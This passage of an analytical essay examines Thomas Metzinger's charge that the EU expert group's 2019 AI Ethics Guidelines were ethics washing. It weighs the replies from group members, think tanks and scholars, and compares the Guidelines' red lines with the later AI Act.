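| Citizen scoring | Critical concern; any scoring needs a clear justification | Ban on scoring that leads to harmful treatment in an unrelated setting, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
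| Automated identification by face recognition | Critical concern; use needs a clear basis in law | Ban on real-time use by police in public places, with three exceptions; high-risk rules for later identification from December 2027 |
| AI in disguise | Critical concern; people should know or be able to ask | No general ban; duty to inform people since August 2026 |
| AI beyond human understanding or control | No separate entry; short paragraph and footnote on long-term concerns | No ban; duties to manage systemic risks for the most capable general-purpose models |

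## How did other members and commentators respond?

Metzinger had made his main complaints before the op-ed. On 19 March 2019, the last day of the group's final meeting on the Guidelines, he was also on the programme of an event at the European Parliament. In his slides, Metzinger (2019) used the phrase "strongly industry-dominated" and noted that the Guidelines no longer contained non-negotiable red lines. He repeated the phrase in Paris.

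Most people who responded over the following years commented on the Guidelines, the group or ethics washing in general, and few answered the op-ed itself. Dignum appears not to have published a reply, and Floridi discussed the same issues in an article that was not a reply to the op-ed.

### Did industry have too many seats?

Pachl, the consumer representative, told Klöver and Fanta that the group was too dominated by industry and that its membership did not adequately reflect its mandate. She said industry members, especially Bonefeld-Dahl, played down the risks of AI in the discussions. She also found it remarkable that no academic expert on data protection was in the group, given how much data AI uses.

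The two journalists said that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times: by its own AI expert, by the trade association DigitalEurope, and by the chair, Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. This slightly overstates SAP's representation, since DigitalEurope speaks for dozens of companies, but it shows why counting seats can understate a single company's influence.

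Fanny Hidvégi of the digital rights organisation Access Now was also a member. In Access Now's *Laying down the law on AI*, she and her colleague Daniel Leufer wrote that the Commission had created a "clear imbalance" that gave industry's concerns too much influence. They wrongly called the business representatives a majority, when industry held at most half of the seats. Their account supports Pachl's, but the two are not fully independent because Access Now and Pachl's organisation, BEUC, had issued a joint press release on the Guidelines.

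Others saw the same mixture of members as a strength. In a DIGITALEUROPE statement on 8 April, Bonefeld-Dahl called the Guidelines a "breakthrough" because such a diverse group had produced them. Hegemann (2019) reported in *Eine Frage der Ethik*, an article for the German news site ZEIT ONLINE, that Roberto Viola, the head of DG CONNECT, said the Commission had tried to make the Guidelines as inclusive as possible. Both statements came too early to be replies to the op-ed.

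Smuha, the group's coordinator, gives the fullest defence of its composition, though she does not name Metzinger. She says the Commission already had a statement of ethical principles from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an advisory body of academics, and the new group discussed it at its first meeting. The next step was to work out what a developer should do to protect, for example, human autonomy. She argues that this required engineers, computer scientists and lawyers as well as philosophers. It also required companies, because they would be applying the Guidelines voluntarily, and civil society organisations to speak for workers and consumers.

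The Commission also wanted a balance of gender, age and geographic origin. Smuha reports that the 52 experts covered 28 countries and that 44 per cent were women. She admits that the group's size made the work harder. Another Commission expert group, on digital change and the labour market, also had nine months but only nine members.

This is a good case for including companies, but it does not explain why they needed almost half of the seats. A balance of countries and genders does not address Pachl's complaint either, which was about the balance of interests. In his slides, Metzinger quoted a warning from the academic statement that the group had started from: a debate dominated by certain "regions, disciplines, demographics or industry actors" could exclude wider interests. The warning supports his complaint about industry, but because it also mentions disciplines, it would apply to a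 group made up mostly of ethicists too.

### Do voluntary guidelines get in the way of law?

Pachl called non-binding guidelines "far too little". She wanted the debate to focus on legislation on product safety, data protection and liability. If several companies contribute to an AI system that injures someone, for example, the victim needs to know which of them is responsible. Only a law could settle that, though the Guidelines could encourage companies to think about it.

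Hidvégi and Leufer agreed that the Guidelines could only be a first step. They worried that a company might dismiss the violation of an ethical principle as collateral damage, whereas human rights apply in all circumstances. They wanted companies to meet every legal and human rights requirement before engaging in open ethical reflection. After the Guidelines came out, they also urged the Commission to set out Europe's red lines, so at least one member besides Metzinger publicly asked for red lines.

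But Access Now also thought the Guidelines could help regulation. The principles rest on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is already law, so legislators could turn them into binding rules more easily than principles a company had invented for itself. Metzinger feared the Guidelines would have the opposite effect. Either outcome is possible, depending on what politicians do with the text.

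Smuha describes ethics and law as "both necessary, neither sufficient". Laws can lag behind technology or fit a problem badly. Ethics can offer guidance in the meantime, but it cannot replace enforceable rules. She thinks critics of the Guidelines' non-binding status blamed the wrong people, because the Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines and an expert group has no power to make law. In her view, these critics also confused ethics with law, the same mistake they had found in the December draft.

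She compares judging the EU's approach by the Guidelines alone to looking at a single flower in a meadow, and gives four reasons:

- many EU regulations already applied to AI
- the EU regularly reviews and updates its regulations
- the Commission was speeding up some of these reviews because of new technologies such as AI
- nobody had declared a moratorium on new regulation

Smuha adds that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, had promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. But the Commission published only a White Paper in that time and did not propose the AI Act until April 2021. The promise still shows that the Commission's leadership thought legislation was needed despite the Guidelines.

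These points are a strong answer to the claim that the Commission had chosen ethics instead of law, but they are less relevant to what companies hoped to gain. Smuha also praises the trial of the assessment list for "focusing on learning rather than rushing" into regulation. This could help Metzinger's case, because someone who suspects industry of stalling would see a trial lasting several months as more delay. Smuha would answer that regulators who understand the technology write better laws, which is reasonable if those laws are then passed.

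In *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, published in May, Floridi (2019) separates two practices that people often call ethics washing. "Ethics bluewashing" means making misleading claims or taking superficial measures to look more ethical than one is. Setting up a powerless or uncritical advisory group can be an example. "Ethics lobbying" means exploiting ethics to delay, weaken, replace or avoid good and necessary legislation. Metzinger mainly accuses industry of what Floridi calls ethics lobbying. The distinction is useful because a company's products can expose bluewashing, whereas proof of lobbying has to come from its dealings with lawmakers.

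Floridi takes both practices seriously, but sees the Guidelines as part of the solution to a related problem, "ethics shopping", in which organisations choose whichever principles suit what they already do. He calls the Guidelines a "significant improvement" because they give the EU a public standard, which makes this easier to notice. He also warns that even the suspicion of ethics lobbying can discredit self-regulation, which he considers valuable where the law is missing or unclear. Floridi disclosed that he was a member of the group, so he was assessing a text he had helped to write. A common standard also does little to stop companies from signing up to it and then ignoring it.

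### Was the text too weak or too negative?

Smuha argues that some opinions about the Guidelines were irreconcilable. Some commenters on the December draft found its tone too negative about AI and others found it too optimistic, and the members were just as divided. The members did not share a vocabulary at first, since "bias" means one thing to a computer scientist and another to an ethicist. They eventually reached consensus on the document as a whole, with fundamental rights as their common ground.

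The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with staff in Washington and Brussels, was among those who found the draft too negative. In its *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, the think tank welcomed the Guidelines' non-binding status but complained that the group exaggerated AI's harms and overlooked existing benefits. It dismissed the idea that user trust would make European AI competitive as "wishful thinking". It also feared that voluntary guidelines could become "backdoor regulation" if authorities penalised companies that did not adopt them.

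Several of its objections concerned the red lines and the long-term risks. The Center for Data Innovation argued that:

- scoring by governments is often harmless, as when state schools grade their pupils
- people do not need a right to know that they are dealing with AI, because this assumes that AI is inherently risky
- decisions about autonomous weapons lay outside the group's mandate
- the long-term risks were closer to science fiction than to science

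The group's cuts to the passages on government scoring and long-term risks met some of these objections. But it kept the passages on autonomous weapons and covert AI, and the transparency requirement, which the think tank had wanted to remove. The overlap does not show that this submission changed anything, because many others had also commented and the members already disagreed about the long-term risks. The objection about scoring was a good one, and the AI Act's narrower ban avoids the problem.

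Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, thought the final text was too weak. He recommended Metzinger's "candid and sincere reflections" and agreed that industry uses ethical debates to buy time. But he was not a member of the group and offered no evidence about what companies had done there. He is a more reliable source on the content, some of which he had worked on with Metzinger.

Hegemann lists more red lines than the op-ed does. Besides citizen scoring and automated identification, the list includes creating artificial consciousness and letting AI systems make ethical decisions on their own. If the list is accurate, some of the red lines overlapped with the long-term risks. The academics were divided on those risks, and Floridi and Dignum reportedly threatened to withdraw over them.

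Smuha's remark that the camps often included members from different backgrounds is therefore more relevant to Metzinger's charge. Industry may still have led the opposition to the term "red lines" and the bans on present-day uses, as Metzinger and Pachl say, but academics probably helped defeat the more speculative prohibitions.

### Did the Commission use its ethicists as a "fig leaf"?

In April 2020, a year after the op-ed, Metzinger defended the group's work against the Commission when he and Coeckelbergh criticised the Commission's White Paper. *Warum das EU-Weißbuch zur Künstlichen Intelligenz enttäuscht* ("Why the EU White Paper on artificial intelligence disappoints") is the German version of their critique (Coeckelbergh and Metzinger, 2020).

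In the English version, in Tagesspiegel Background, they complained that the Commission had not waited for the group's final results or sent the White Paper to the group's members, who had to read about it in the press. They added that the Commission had ignored the group's proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics, and concluded that the few ethicists among the 52 members had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

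The article is more favourable to the Commission than that phrase suggests. The two philosophers still saw conceptual problems in calling a technology trustworthy, but they found the Commission's continued emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable", a much milder judgement than "conceptual nonsense". They also welcomed the attention to climate change and to mental harm. They thought the best proposal was to check AI systems before companies could sell them in Europe, because this would encourage developers to consider ethics from the start.

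They objected mainly that these checks would cover only high-risk uses in certain sectors. They argued that software often moves from one use to another and that its risks change over time, so anything not clearly labelled high-risk could go unchecked. They also asked whether the arms industry had intervened, since the White Paper did not mention autonomous weapons. They gave no evidence that it had, and the omission alone is weak evidence because the White Paper did not cover military AI at all.

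In 2019 Metzinger mostly blamed companies for the ethics washing inside the group. In the 2020 article, he and Coeckelbergh instead accused the Commission of first using ethics to decorate its investment strategy and then dropping it altogether. Yet the White Paper proposed binding requirements, which Metzinger had said he wanted. By then he was complaining partly that the Commission was regulating too narrowly and partly that it was doing so without the ethicists. Only the first complaint has much to do with avoiding regulation.

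### What does the charge imply about ethics?

The op-ed strongly influenced academic writing about ethics washing. Schultz, Conti and Seele (2024), in *Digital ethicswashing*, reviewed the research and found that the issue became prominent with Metzinger's criticism in 2019. They sort the literature into five themes: ethics washing, "ethics bashing", policymaking and regulation, watchdogs, and academia.

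Schultz and colleagues' definition of ethics washing fits the Guidelines poorly. It covers misleading communication that makes AI look ethical when there is no substantive ethical theory, argument or application behind it, or when no ethicists are involved. The group that wrote the Guidelines included ethicists, and Metzinger praised the text's grounding in fundamental values. Under this definition, the charge therefore depends on whether the final text says enough about applications.

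Green calls Metzinger's account a "particularly striking" example of ethics washing. He compares the removal of the red lines to the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where biologists discussed the safety of genetic engineering. The organisers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda. According to Green, they wanted to appear united and responsible, and to persuade politicians that biologists could regulate themselves.

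The comparison is partly right, because some members of the expert group also wanted a "positive vision" and avoided the most divisive language. But the group discussed the contested uses, published most of them as critical concerns, and recommended a ban on mass scoring two months later. It also included consumer and civil rights organisations, which had no interest in letting industry regulate itself.

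Green bases his account of the episode on Metzinger's alone and simplifies it in places. He writes that industry representatives eager for a "positive vision" removed the red lines, but Metzinger did not say that everyone who wanted such a vision came from industry. Green's version therefore makes the case against industry seem clearer than the op-ed did.

Green also discusses a second insider, Rodrigo Ochigame, a former member of an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab. Ochigame wrote in December 2019 that technology companies had promoted "ethical AI" to avoid enforceable restrictions. Some critics thought this ignored the many scholars and activists who used ethics to expose harm. Others agreed with Ochigame and said that their own work was not "AI ethics". Ochigame's testimony makes it more plausible that companies generally use ethics this way, but it concerns American institutions and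 cannot show what happened in Brussels.

As van Maanen (2022) explains in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, the legal scholar Elettra Bietti warns that attacks on ethics washing can become attacks on ethics itself, which she calls "ethics bashing". People who do this treat moral philosophy as a public relations tool or an academic pursuit detached from practice, when it can help them judge any policy, including self-regulation. Metzinger does not do this, since he wanted more ethicists and more independent ethics. But people can easily repeat his label without his praise for the Guidelines, and someone who hears only the label may dismiss the Guidelines without reading them.

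Van Maanen agrees that companies' use of ethics differs from ethics as a valuable activity, but asks why ethics is so easy to misuse. He blames a style of ethics that produces lists of general principles. Companies can easily publish such lists, and they put more effort into writing them than into enforcing them. His main example is a framework of AI principles that Floridi wrote with Josh Cowls.

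Van Maanen recalls a US commission on medical research in the 1970s. Its members had very different beliefs but could usually agree about particular cases, and they began to disagree when they discussed the moral principles behind their judgements. He therefore proposes, as an alternative, that people study a practice closely and ask who does what to whom, and for whose benefit. He would call this work politics, because companies find political demands harder to use in their public relations.

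The expert group had almost the opposite experience, as its members accepted four general principles but could not agree on how to treat particular uses such as scoring. Discussing cases may be easier when nobody present stands to lose money from the answer. Van Maanen's argument supports Metzinger's view that the Guidelines needed more substance about real applications. It gives less support to Metzinger's proposal to move the debate to universities, because van Maanen doubts that philosophers are best placed to say what others should do.

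### How do institutions co-opt ethicists?

More recent work concerns the position of ethicists. *When There's no Fun in Funding*, a Daily Nous guest post by Herzog, Hoijtink, van Maanen and colleagues, describes ethics washing as a way for companies to use researchers' credibility without giving them real influence. In one example, based on a real case, a legal scholar refuses to advise a surveillance project because she thinks it conflicts with human rights. The applicants list her as its ethics adviser anyway, and the project wins funding.

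Paula Boddington, who has written a book on AI ethics, commented on the post that almost 20 years earlier she had joined an EU-funded genomics project to work on its ethics and found basically nothing for her to do. The research was already under way, and she believed the role existed to improve the project's chances of getting funding.

Herzog and colleagues argue that researchers in Metzinger's position should leave or speak out. Metzinger signed the Guidelines, then spoke out, and was still a member of the expert group a year later. Their post also considers a common reason for staying, that someone less careful might take the job. They think this excuse could justify almost anything, so they want academics to agree on limits together. That would have been difficult in the expert group, where the ethicists disagreed about what the text should contain.

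Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, argues that criticism of AI can obscure people's own responsibility for the values and behaviour that AI systems embody. Blaming industry alone for the Guidelines could similarly obscure the responsibility of the members from universities, civil society and public bodies who also signed them.
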